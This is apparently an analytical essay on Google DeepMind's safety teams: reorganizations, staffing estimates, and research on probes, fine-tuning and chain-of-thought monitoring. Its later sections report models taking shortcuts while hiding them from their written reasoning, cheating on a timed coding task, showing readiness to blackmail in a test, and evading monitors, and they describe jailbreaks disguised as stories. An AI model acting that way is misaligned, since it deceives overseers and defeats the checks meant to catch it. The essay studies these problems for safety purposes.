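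Google said Hassabis wanted to concentrate on science and on the arrival of AGI, which he told staff he felt was "close at hand". This is believable, since he had been handing over daily work for about a year. Gemini 3.5 Pro, the company's next flagship model, had also missed release dates in June and July, and several leading researchers had left. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), an engineer remarked that Google usually responds with a huge reorganization when something there does badly.

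Three engineers told Nolan that the change moved power from London to California and reduced the laboratory's independence. One called it a "small step" that continued a trend. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying much of the leadership would stay in London and the unit would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research. The engineers spoke anonymously, and the article does not identify any of them as a safety researcher, so their account is better evidence of the mood in the laboratory than of what happened to safety work.

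The messages to staff from Pichai and Hassabis in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* did not mention the safety teams, although Hassabis wrote about the need to get the next steps right for humanity. Kavukcuoglu sent his own memo. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* quoted him as saying that the mission to build AI responsibly had not changed, but that his main focus was delivering the plans for Gemini and the unit had to work with "absolute intention and velocity". The omission of the safety teams is not very significant, since Hassabis did not mention them in his 2023 letter about the merger either.

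The more important change affects disagreements between a safety team and Gemini's managers. Hassabis was never a neutral judge of these, because he was responsible for Gemini too. But he had spent years asking for limits on what Google could do with DeepMind's technology, and his scientific projects mattered to him at least as much as a chatbot did. A researcher who thought a release was unsafe could hope that the head of the laboratory would listen. The laboratory's head is now the executive whose stated priority is Gemini's schedule, and the next person above that executive is Pichai. Hassabis will advise them both, and people may well listen to a Nobel laureate who co-founded DeepMind, but neither message gives him authority over a release.

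None of this proves that Kavukcuoglu will be less careful. He has been at the laboratory for 13 years and was a lead author of its 2022 account of how it reviewed the release of AlphaFold. The worry is more about his position than about him, because anyone who held it would have the same incentives.

### The responsibility team's move to global affairs

About three weeks later, staff learned that Google would move one of Google DeepMind's own safety groups, the AI responsibility team of about 90 people, to global affairs in early September. Erin Woo reported the move in the Wall Street Journal in late August, having seen the internal email announcing it and discussions on a staff message board. *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, an account of the Journal's report by the whistleblower advocacy group Blueprint for Free Speech, described the move as part of a broader integration of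 the laboratory with the rest of Google.

The team tested Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, meaning roughly whether a model could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. It also studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. This work is closer to ethics research than to dangerous-capability testing, and its results may be awkward for a company that wants people to spend more time with its chatbot.

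Some members worried that they would see less of what Gemini's developers were doing. It is hard to know which questions to ask about a system without knowing what its developers want it to do. If they are training a model to remember a user's earlier conversations, a psychologist would want to start studying emotional dependence well before the feature's release. Testers could also miss dangers, and DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) specifically mentioned concern about cybersecurity threats in new models.

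*Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that staff told their managers the move would also weaken the team's independence. This is probably because global affairs, which the team would join, has to persuade governments and the public to think well of Google. A finding that Gemini makes some lonely users lonelier would be useful to a researcher but very unwelcome to a lobbyist, who might have to explain it to a legislator. Distance from the developers ought to make the team more independent of them, but the team could lose its access to them and still work for managers with an interest in its results.

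One argument for putting the team in global affairs is that a manager there does not answer for Gemini's release date, and so has less reason to hurry a test. People who deal with regulators also have reason to want accurate warnings, since learning about a danger from a newspaper would be much worse for them. Google said that many of its teams work on AI safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together strengthened "their ability to inform safety for our models and products". Some members of the team were unconvinced and asked to transfer to research groups that were staying in Google DeepMind, but Google refused.

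There is little public evidence about these fears. The fuller accounts all rely on the Journal's report, which does not seem to have established how many of the 90 shared them. The fears were also predictions that people made before the move. The refused transfers are the most informative detail, because asking for a new job is a bigger step than complaining on a message board. The refusals also show that Google wanted to keep the team together, which is equally consistent with its stated reason and with a wish for tighter control.

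### Which teams stayed

The reports of the move concern the responsibility team and do not mention the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, Google DeepMind's main group for technical work on existential risk. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) described that team as part of Google DeepMind and as working closely with Gemini's developers. If it stayed, as seems likely, Google's safety work is now split between the two divisions. Researchers who study whether a model might deceive or sabotage its overseers would still be in the same division as the developers, while many of the people who test whether it could help a terrorist or harm its users are now in the other.

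Google needs both groups to judge a new model. Its published Frontier Safety Framework sets the rules for testing its strongest models for dangerous capabilities and deciding what protections they need. The framework covers weapons of mass destruction as well as models that act against their developers' wishes. In 2024 the AGI Safety and Alignment Team did much of the work on the framework. Shah and Farquhar reported that by July 2026 the work had spread to "a huge number of teams across Google" and that risk assessments drew on many partner teams.

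This partly supports Google's position. If dozens of teams in different divisions already contribute to a risk assessment, one more boundary between teams may not matter much. The AGI Safety and Alignment Team has also worked with Google's security staff to build monitoring into the AI agents the company uses internally, so groups with different managers can cooperate.

But Shah and Farquhar also give an example of why being close to the developers helps. Their team worked on probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity and can flag attempts to misuse it. Adding probes to Gemini was complicated because it affected many parts of the system that runs the model, and it helped that Google had begun preparing well before it needed them. Outsiders can suggest such a change but would find it much harder to make. The responsibility team's testers may depend less on the developers,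 since testing a model does not require rebuilding it, but they do need early access to it.

### "Closer" in 2024 and in 2026

Google explained moves in opposite directions in similar terms. In 2024 it wanted its responsible AI researchers closer to the models, and in 2026 it wanted its responsibility teams closer together. These reasons do not strictly contradict each other, since a company might sensibly put the people who change how a model behaves next to its developers and the people who test it somewhere else. Google had already divided its teams roughly this way by April 2024, when it moved some to the laboratory after earlier moving others to Trust and Safety.

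The responsibility team also studies how people use chatbots, which weakens this explanation because that work is research, not testing of finished models. Pichai argued in 2024 that such research improves when it happens near the people who build and scale the models, and his argument applies to these studies as much as to the teams he moved then. Google did not say in its statement what had changed since.

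Internal politics may explain these moves better than any theory of how to organize safety work. Teams moved into Google DeepMind in 2024, when Hassabis was gaining control, and the responsibility team moved out in 2026, a month after he gave up running the laboratory. No public document connects his change of role to the team's transfer, and Google may have planned the transfer long before August. If the pattern is real, though, the safety teams' position depends largely on which executive is gaining power, and they could move again after the next change in leadership.

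It is not clear that the people transferred in 2026 were the same ones transferred in 2024, so the second move may not have been a reversal of the first. Neither Google's 2024 note nor the 2026 reports identify the teams in enough detail to compare them. As far as anyone can tell, Google DeepMind also had responsibility staff who had not come in the 2024 transfer. Its job advertisement *AGI Safety Manager* was for a post in a group called Responsible Development & Innovation. The 90 people may have come from that group, from the former Google Research teams, or from both.

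The team has worked under global affairs only since September 2026, and little is publicly known about how the arrangement has turned out. It would be most useful to know how long before a release its testers now receive a new Gemini model, and how that compares with when they worked in the same unit as the model's developers. Google did not address this in its statement about the move.

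## How many people work on safety

Google does not regularly publish how many people work on safety at Google DeepMind. The best public count comes from Rohin Shah, who said in reply to a reader's question in August 2024 that between 30 and 50 people worked on AGI alignment and frontier safety, depending on who is counted. Frontier safety covers capability tests and the Frontier Safety Framework. Shah left out people working on present-day safety, such as those who train Gemini to refuse harmful requests, and people who study how to make models resist deliberate attacks.

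That month the team also reported that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. These rates give an estimate of its size just before the merger:

size at the start of 2023 = size in August 2024 / (1.39 × 1.37)

The two growth factors multiply to about 1.90, so a group of 30 to 50 people in August 2024 would have had about 16 to 26 at the start of 2023. A group of 40, the middle of Shah's range, would have grown from 21 to 29 during 2023 and then to 40 by August 2024.

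The calculation assumes that the growth rates are similar however the team is defined. Shah calculated them for one "specific but arbitrary" definition and expected others to give similar results. The calculation also assumes that the 39% covers the calendar year, in which case some of the growth came before the merger in April.

The only independent check on the estimate is a 2022 figure of roughly 20 to 25 full-time staff on DeepMind's two alignment teams, which fits it well. The match is slightly weaker evidence because the 2024 count included frontier safety, while the 2022 figure left out Allan Dafoe's governance group, which had helped develop capability tests before the merger. By 2024, Dafoe was one of the combined team's leaders.

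DeepMind's team of researchers most concerned with existential risk nearly doubled in the roughly 20 months to August 2024, although some observers had feared in April 2023 that safety work would lose people to Gemini. Google was cutting thousands of jobs during the same period. Some of the team's new members may have transferred from other parts of Google, which would make the team larger without adding to the number of safety researchers in the company.

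### After August 2024

The team has kept recruiting but has not published another headcount. In February 2025 it advertised for research scientists and engineers, and Shah wrote that a shortage of people limited its work far more than anything else. He did not expect another public hiring round that year. When Wiblin interviewed him on 4 December 2025, Shah said there were a couple of openings and that his team was hiring quite a bit less than Anthropic and OpenAI. One opening was for an engineer to run dangerous-capability tests and write up the results.

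Recruitment seems to have picked up by the following summer. *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) advertised several roles across all of the team's research areas, mainly in London and San Francisco. Shah and Farquhar's summary of the team's work, published the same month, covered seven areas, including a fairly new one on aligning current Gemini models. A team doing all this probably hasn't shrunk much since 2024, although one person can work in several areas and some new hires only replace people who have left.

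The latest figure is therefore more than two years old, and any estimate of the team's current size is a guess. If the team had 40 people in August 2024, it would have had about 77 by August 2026 if it kept growing at its 2023 rate, or still 40 if it only replaced people who left.

Hiring across the laboratory suggests slower growth. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) reported figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff using public information. Google DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two for each one who left in the third quarter of 2026. Nolan gives no separate figure for safety researchers, who might be easier to keep than other staff if they care a great deal about the work, or harder if Anthropic wants them more.

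### Safety staff as a share of the laboratory

A safety team can double in size and still become a smaller share of its laboratory. This hardly matters for some research. Studying how to judge debates between AI systems, for example, gets no harder when the company hires more people to work on the Gemini app. Other safety work grows with the laboratory, because more developers build more models and features that need checking. The share also roughly indicates how much managers prioritize safety when hiring.

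The merger would have lowered the share of staff working on safety even if every safety researcher stayed. Suppose DeepMind had 1,500 staff, of whom 20 (1.3%) worked on AGI safety. If 1,000 people then joined from Google Brain, none of them AGI safety researchers, the share would fall to 0.8%, and the team would have to grow to 33 to restore the original share. These numbers are invented because Google did not say how many people came from Brain. The later transfers of Google Research's model builders and the Gemini app team would have had a similar effect. Brain had researchers working on security and privacy, so the fall would be smaller under a broader definition of safety.

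Calculating the real share requires the laboratory's total headcount, which is hard to find. Its British company accounts don't give one, because other Alphabet companies employ its whole workforce. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024) does give staff costs, which rose 39%, from £594.5 million in 2022 to £826.2 million in 2023. The AGI safety team also grew by 39% that year, but this doesn't show that it kept pace with the rest of the laboratory, because staff costs depend on pay per person as well as headcount.

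This is almost certainly a coincidence. SignHouse's *DeepMind Revenue and Growth Statistics (2024)* puts staff costs at £807 million in 2021, which means they fell by about a quarter in 2022. DeepMind probably did not lose a quarter of its staff that year. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023) attributes the fall in expenses to lower staff costs, including pay in shares, whose value can change a lot while the number of staff stays the same. The accounts also cover only a British company with no foreign branches, so they probably miss most of what the merger added in California. The directors wrote that bringing the two laboratories together had "no impact on the operations of the company" in 2023.

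The remaining headcount figures are outside estimates. Some years before the merger, Hassabis told an interviewer that DeepMind had more than 700 staff, up from about 100 when Google bought it, according to Business Insider. SignHouse, a website that collects statistics from elsewhere, gives 1,567 for 2022, which is suspiciously exact but fits the general picture of a company with well over a thousand people. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?* estimates 4,013 staff in March 2026, up 109% since 2023, which implies about 1,900 in 2023. The workforce-data company classes 22% of the staff as sales and marketing, which is strange for a research laboratory, so its method may be counting some of the wrong people. Another publicly available number, for 2025, is about 6,000.

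The table combines these totals with the counts of AGI safety staff. Revelio Labs reports 2.5% growth in the year to March 2026, which would put its March 2025 total at about 3,900.

| | AGI safety staff | Total staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind in 2022, with SignHouse's total | 20–25 | 1,567 | 1.3–1.6% |
| Google DeepMind, with Revelio Labs' total for March 2025 | 30–50 (August 2024) | about 3,900 | 0.8–1.3% |
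| Google DeepMind, with the higher total for 2025 | 30–50 (August 2024) | about 6,000 | 0.5–0.8% |

AGI safety staff therefore probably made up a smaller share of the laboratory after the merger than before it. The share could have fallen slightly or by more than half, and the totals are too unreliable to narrow this down. The last two rows also make the fall look somewhat too large, because they compare a safety count from 2024 with a total from 2025, by which time the team may have grown. If Revelio Labs' total is right, the team would have needed 51 to 64 people in March 2026 to match its 2022 share, which it could have reached with fairly modest hiring since 2024. If the total was 6,000, it would have needed 77 to 96, which seems unlikely.

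A comparison with technical staff alone is more favorable to Google. Google DeepMind's research and engineering workforce has grown by about 27% a year since 2022, according to Zeki Data, whose figures exclude managers, interns and non-technical staff. At that rate, it would have grown by about 49% between the start of 2023 and August 2024, while the AGI safety team grew by 90%. The comparison assumes that the average rate applied during those months. It also depends on whether Zeki Data counted Brain's staff as part of Google DeepMind from the beginning, which Nolan does not say.

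If it did, the two results are consistent. The share would have dropped when Brain's staff arrived, then partly recovered because the safety team grew faster than the rest of the technical staff. This seems most likely, though nobody outside Google can confirm it.

In the same data, Google DeepMind grew far more slowly than its rivals. Technical staff grew by 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic, both from a much smaller base. Shah guessed in early 2025 that Anthropic's safety team was already substantially larger than his own.

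### Who counts as safety staff

All these shares leave out the AI responsibility team, which had about 90 members when Google moved it to global affairs in September 2026. That was roughly two or three times as many people as Shah counted in 2024. Leaving the team out is hard to justify, since its weapons tests dealt with risks that the Frontier Safety Framework also covers.

Adding the team to the 2024 count gives 120 to 140 people, or about 3% of Revelio Labs' total for March 2026. The percentage is rough because the counts are two years apart. Google DeepMind lost between two thirds and three quarters of its safety staff in September 2026 by the broad definition, but none by Shah's narrower one. The staff it lost still worked for Google.

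Even the broad count misses a lot of people, because Gemini Safety, which trains the current models to behave safely, is a separate team with its own recruitment. *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind*, a job advertisement, describes a role rethinking safety training for models that plan and act over long periods. It calls filtering a model's answers and training it to refuse requests inadequate for such systems. The new scientist would work closely with the AGI safety team on what sounds very much like alignment research. A member of the AGI safety team said in 2024 that there was no sharp line between the two groups. The size of Gemini Safety is not public.

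Google's security department also employs safety staff. Shah said in the December 2025 interview that it was hiring engineers for AI control, which means limiting and monitoring a model's actions in case it is working against its developers. He expected the medium-term case for Gemini's safety against that danger to rest mainly on control. These engineers would work closely with Shah's team but not count toward its headcount.

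Frontier safety work is now spread over so many teams at Google that a headcount may no longer make much sense. A security engineer might, for example, spend one day a week protecting Gemini from theft. Counting everyone like this as a safety worker would give a very large number, while counting only their hours on safety would require records that Google has not published. Google could honestly claim that hundreds of its employees work on AI safety, and a critic could honestly reply that only a few dozen work mainly on existential risk.

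The narrow count is better for comparing the laboratory before and after the merger, because it follows roughly the same group of people. It is a poor guide to whether Google has enough staff to check its models, since most of the checking may now happen outside that group. No similar series exists for ethics researchers. DeepMind's ethics unit has no public headcount from after its launch in 2017, and it is unclear how many of the 90 people in the responsibility team did comparable research.

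### Computing power

Safety researchers also need computing power. Testing whether a change in training makes a large model more honest, for example, may require training several versions of it on chips that Gemini's developers could have used instead. A team could therefore gain people and still lack the computing power for the experiments it most wanted to run.

Google does not seem to have published how much computing power its safety teams receive in any year, either as an amount or as a share of the laboratory's total. DeepMind's accounts do not provide a basis for estimating it. At the end of 2023, the company's equipment, furniture and building work had a combined book value of £284,000, so the machines that trained its models must have belonged to other parts of Alphabet.

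The only direct evidence about the AGI safety team's computing power comes from its recruitment posts. In February 2025 Shah wrote that a lack of computing power was not holding back any of the team's projects, and that he did not expect this to change in the foreseeable future. He added that more computing power would help, but that people were much scarcer. He estimated that a small percentage increase in staff would do about ten times as much good as the same percentage increase in computing power. In July 2026 Farquhar and Shah listed "substantial amounts of compute" among the reasons to join.

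People recruiting researchers have a reason to be positive, but Shah's claim was specific, and new colleagues would soon have found out if it was false. He also admitted other drawbacks in the same post, including that experiments took longer at Google DeepMind than they had during his doctorate and that the software broke more often.

A more serious problem is that researchers choose projects they expect to be able to carry out. Someone who knows managers will never approve a month on thousands of chips will probably propose a smaller experiment, which will then have all the computing power it needs. Shah's statement is good evidence that his team could do the work it had planned in early 2025, but much weaker evidence that the team could have had a large share of the laboratory's chips if it had asked.

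## How alignment research moved toward Gemini

Shah and Farquhar wrote in July 2026 that the AGI Safety and Alignment Team had historically preferred conceptual methods that might still work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It had avoided problems that were current priorities for Gemini, because these took a lot of effort and seemed poor analogies for future risks. The team now concentrates more on getting its methods into the systems that Google's customers and staff use.

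In August 2024, before this change, *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) described the team's three "big bets": amplified oversight (helping people supervise systems more capable than themselves), tests for dangerous capabilities, and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a network computes its answers.

| Area | August 2024 | July 2026 |
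|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Mostly sparse autoencoders | Probes, investigations of suspicious behavior, research tools |
| Amplified oversight | Debate, in theory and experiments | Debate, mostly experiments |
| Training of current Gemini models | Left to the separate Gemini Safety team | A new area, Deep Alignment, working with Gemini teams |
| Monitoring | Among the plans for later | Readable reasoning, and monitors for AI agents inside Google |
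| Theory of agency | Causal models of agents | The same, plus tests of whether language models pursue goals |

The 2024 and 2026 agendas differ, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. The team was already running capability tests on Gemini in 2024, and much of its older research remains in the 2026 agenda. The 2024 agenda also came out 16 months after the merger, so joining Gemini's developers in one unit did not immediately change what most of the team studied.

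### The reasons for the change

Shah and Farquhar's main reason is that today's models probably resemble the future systems that could greatly speed up AI research. If so, a method that makes Gemini more honest now has a good chance of working on those systems too. They also think some early choices may persist. For instance, a company that keeps its models' reasoning readable today may find it easier to do the same with later models. Finally, they want to be prepared in case powerful AI arrives soon. If a near-future Gemini model helps design its successors, it would be important to have aligned that model.

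Work on current models could crowd out work on harder problems. A chatbot's mistakes are mostly visible, and developers can test whether a fix works. But the team was set up to prevent failures such as a system that understands its situation and hides its aims, and practice on visible mistakes may be poor preparation for that. New Gemini models will also keep bringing problems of their own, so a team can keep postponing the harder work without anyone deciding to abandon it. The team's old objection that Gemini's priorities take a lot of effort still applies.

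Whether the change was wise depends largely on how gradual AI progress will be. Shah told Wiblin that researchers can make progress on supervising superhuman systems and on interpretability by experimenting with existing models. He accepted that some risk would remain when AI first became powerful enough to take over, but he knew of no argument strong enough for him to expect catastrophic misalignment by default. Someone who expects a sudden jump in abilities, or expects capable models to conceal their goals, has much less reason to think that lessons from Gemini will apply to later models.

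Shah also expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, to take years rather than months. This slightly weakens the argument from short timelines, since a slower explosion would leave more time for research on later systems. But even a modest chance of short timelines could justify assigning some of the team to Gemini.

Preparing for distant systems is difficult partly because views about what will help can change within a few years. Shah recalled that two or three years earlier, people had liked the idea of training models on more alignment research so that the models could later help with it. Many now favor removing such material because a model might learn from it to act like a malicious AI or evade safeguards. Shah used this example to argue against binding safety commitments, but it also supports working on problems that researchers can test.

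### The turn from sparse autoencoders

In 2024 the interpretability researchers put most of their effort into sparse autoencoders. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called activations, and changes the list as the text passes through its layers. A single number rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognize. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list x as a sum of entries from a large dictionary:

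x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations, each f measures how strongly that pattern is present, and b is a constant. Training penalizes the autoencoder for reconstructing x badly and for using many patterns at once. Researchers hoped that each pattern would match one concept, such as danger or a question mark, so that they could tell which concepts a model was using. The team published two new autoencoder designs and released Gemma Scope, a set of autoencoders for every layer of two of Google's small open models.

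The autoencoders were hard to evaluate because nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the same team therefore tested them on the practical task of detecting whether a user's request to Gemma 2, an open model with nine billion parameters, had a harmful purpose.

The researchers trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful ones contained jailbreaks, which are wording meant to get past a model's safety training. The researchers also included harmless prompts that looked alarming, such as ones that asked only how many words a dangerous request contained. They tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training. Smith and colleagues expected autoencoders to do well on this test, since a detector built from a few real concepts should be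 less likely to rely on accidental features of the training prompts.

The researchers compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt of the unfamiliar kind, the probe would rank the harmful one higher about 99.9% of the time. Detectors that used a single autoencoder pattern could not fit even the training prompts. Those that used about 20 patterns did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Further training on chatbot conversations closed only about half of the gap.

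The autoencoders' one benefit was revealing that the harmless training prompts included questions while the harmful ones were all instructions, so a detector could have told the two apart by looking for question marks. The researchers corrected this before the comparison, which slightly favored the linear probe.

Smith and colleagues said they would not have changed direction because of their result alone, but several outside groups had also found autoencoders disappointing on practical tasks. Smith's team moved most of its effort elsewhere and suggested that the field had overinvested in autoencoders. Later evidence has mostly supported them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data in which they knew the true features. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, even though the reconstructions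 explained about 71% of the variation in the data.

Peng, Movva and colleagues defend the method in *Position*, arguing that autoencoders are poor at acting on known concepts but very good at finding ones researchers had not thought of. The test by Smith and colleagues did not measure this strength, because harmful intent was a known concept, although the discovery about question marks is a small example of it. Google DeepMind has also continued to release autoencoders for outsiders to use, in Gemma Scope 2.

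Product pressure does not seem to have caused this change. The researchers had worked hard on autoencoders and had good reason to want them to succeed, the test used an open model instead of Gemini, and independent groups reached similar conclusions. But the way they framed the test favored methods with an immediate use. They reasoned that if autoencoders would eventually help with ambitious goals, autoencoders should already make something new possible. This is sensible, although some research programs take a long time to beat simpler methods.

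### Probes for Gemini

The linear probe's success gave the interpretability researchers a tool to offer Gemini's developers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google could use a second language model to check every request, but this might double the cost of running Gemini. A probe uses activations that Gemini already computes, and costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job.

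Requests for help with cyberattacks are hard for a detector to identify because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. A student may want to know how hackers broke into a credit agency in 2017, and a programmer may want to find weaknesses in their own code. Kramár and colleagues had experts label short requests, both malicious and legitimate. They also tested detectors on conversations that became malicious over several turns, and on attacks buried among code in prompts of around 900,000 tokens.

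The simplest probe, which averages the scores it gives each token, failed on the very long prompts. If an attack takes up 100 tokens that each score 10, and every harmless token scores −1, the attack on its own averages 10. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1, so the probe misses the attack.

The researchers tried using the highest score instead, so that harmless text could not dilute an attack. But in a very long prompt, a probe has hundreds of thousands of chances to score something harmless too highly. The version they selected for further study averages the scores within windows of ten tokens, giving more weight to tokens it has learned to treat as important, and then takes the highest average. The table shows how a few of the methods performed.

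| Method | False alarms on long, ordinary prompts | Long attacks missed | Attacks disguised as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Weighted average over the whole prompt | 0.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Highest scores, in one of several versions | 82.1% | 0.0% | 38.5% |
| Highest average in a ten-token window | 1.2% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the checker | 0.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

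Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but was 22 times more expensive. The windowed probe learned only from short prompts and did almost as well.

Google's business needs affected how the researchers measured success. In their overall score, false alarms on ordinary requests counted ten times as much as missed attacks. The rarity of attacks helps justify this weighting. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate will flag about 100 innocent requests for every attack that occurs. Users would soon complain, and Google might well switch the detector off.

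Kramár and colleagues got their best results by combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used the probe for clear cases and Gemini for the uncertain ones, which were about 8% of the total. The combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the margins of error were wide. Another setting used Gemini so rarely that it cost about a fiftieth as much as using Gemini for every request, and it was still slightly more accurate than Gemini alone.

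The findings informed the probes that Google put into its public versions of Gemini. This is probably the clearest example of what optimists hoped the merger would bring, because safety researchers developed a method and the company used it in its main product.

The probes remain weak against determined attackers. The selected probe missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, and Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense. The probes also address misuse by people, and detecting a model that deceives its developers would be harder, partly because researchers have no reliable collection of real deceptions to train a probe on.

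### Which stage of training makes Gemini safe

The new Deep Alignment researchers and their colleagues in interpretability also study how Gemini's training produces its behavior. Developers first train the model to predict text (pretraining), then to imitate examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). After that, they reward it for doing well on tasks (reinforcement learning). Many alignment researchers worry most about reinforcement learning, because a model may earn the reward without doing what its developers wanted.

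Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* describes an experiment in which researchers took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, and gave them only Gemini's usual supervised fine-tuning. They compared these models with the released versions, which had been through every stage of training.

The tests included moral dilemmas, dangerous requests, and harmless requests that look dangerous. In one programming task, the model had to speed up a program timed by a script it was not allowed to edit, and the researchers counted how often the model cheated. They also ran both kinds of model on 50,000 anonymized prompts from real users and used automatic graders to check for various kinds of bad behavior.

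The partly trained models behaved very similarly to the released ones on all these tests. The researchers had not expected this, and concluded that supervised fine-tuning was a good place to intervene. They warned that the result might not apply to other companies' models or even to later versions of Gemini. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of pretraining, because every model it compared had been through both. It mainly shows that the later training stages changed the models' behavior little on these tests, which may not include the long tasks where reinforcement learning could do the most harm.

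Google DeepMind reported in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that removing bad examples from the fine-tuning data, an obvious next step, works surprisingly poorly. The researchers considered seven possible explanations. They studied three traits that the fine-tuned Gemini had and other models lacked: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and a readiness to use blackmail in a very contrived test. In another project, researchers instead trained models on artificial documents written to instill good principles.

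These studies are a fair test of the argument that work on current models will transfer to later ones. Knowing why filtering fails will be valuable if most companies continue to train models in these stages, but much of what the researchers learned about Gemini 3 could become obsolete if Google changes its methods next year. This kind of research has to be repeated for each generation of models, which takes time away from other projects.

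### Keeping the chain of thought readable

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This gives people a chance to notice a bad plan before the model carries it out. Shah and Farquhar recall that when the team began working on this, a couple of years before its 2026 summary, most researchers they heard from thought the chain of thought was too unfaithful to be useful, because a model's written reasons often differ from what produced its answer.

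The team thought this was true mainly of easy tasks. A model can add two small numbers without writing anything down, so its explanation may be an afterthought. On a task with many sequential steps, the model has to write down intermediate results, because it can do only a limited amount of computation for each token. Secretly sabotaging a company's software would probably be such a task, so the reasoning would have to contain some trace of the plan, even if the model would do better to leave it out.

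*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* tested this argument and found support for it. The team also developed a measure called opaque serial depth, which estimates how much step-by-step computation a model can do without writing anything that people can read. As this amount grows, a monitor that reads the chain of thought becomes less reliable.

Even if the argument is correct, people may not be able to understand what a model writes. Models currently tend to reason in ordinary language because they learned from ordinary text, but training could change this. If developers penalize a model for writing about cheating, it may learn to cheat without writing about it.

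In October 2026 Google described a case where this had happened. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, wrote that Google had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. They cited the result as an example of why the company does not penalize what models write in their reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The accident affected a small training run that did not contribute to any released model.

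During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who watched only for those words would have wrongly thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention shortcuts less often.

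A rough calculation shows how much worse this would be for a monitor. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, 112 of them silently. If the total rose by 26%, it would take 1,260 at the end, about 459 of them silently, so the number of silent shortcuts would roughly quadruple. The real numbers may differ, because the 26% refers to features of the solutions that tend to go with shortcuts rather than a direct count of shortcuts.

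One small run cannot show how strong the effect would be in a full-sized Gemini model, but it is useful evidence because the developers did not intend to produce the effect. Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward system during training of Anthropic's Mythos model. The error went unnoticed for a long time and affected two other models.

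Shah and Farquhar believe the team helped bring about a tentative agreement in the industry that readable reasoning is worth preserving. The team published a good deal on the subject and joined several other organizations in a position paper, but its own account is weak evidence of how much it influenced others. The agreement may also be fragile. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's new Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model do more of its reasoning internally instead of in writing. If such models turn out to be better or cheaper, Google would have to choose between readable reasoning and keeping up with a competitor.

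In December 2025 Shah's median estimate was that chain-of-thought monitoring would stay useful for about four or five years, longer than many of his colleagues expected. This may not hold for Gemini. Cheng pointed out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better than any other current model at controlling what appears in its chain of thought when asked to, and that Gemini models were generally better at this than OpenAI's. A model with this ability might be able to keep a bad plan out of its written reasoning, at least on easier tasks.

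The team has prepared for losing the chain of thought by working on AI control, which means limiting and monitoring what models can do. Shah told Wiblin that the most useful outside research for Google DeepMind had probably been the control work by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. He particularly valued its distinction between trusted models, which are too weak to be very dangerous, and stronger models that developers cannot yet trust. A company can use a trusted model to check a stronger one's work.

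### Getting safety work into Gemini

Shah thinks putting safety work into practice is harder than deciding what to do. He told Wiblin that his team has plenty of ideas, but the many constraints on Gemini make them hard to carry out. The company trains only one set of model weights (the numbers a network learns), and the resulting model has to follow instructions, work in many languages and run quickly, among other things.

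Shah said that when Google finds a safety problem in a released model, it mostly responds with filters outside the model, which it can update much more easily than the weights. That difference explains some of the team's recent projects. A probe has a similar advantage because it reads Gemini's internal activations without changing its answers. The research on fine-tuning deals with the harder problem of changing the weights.

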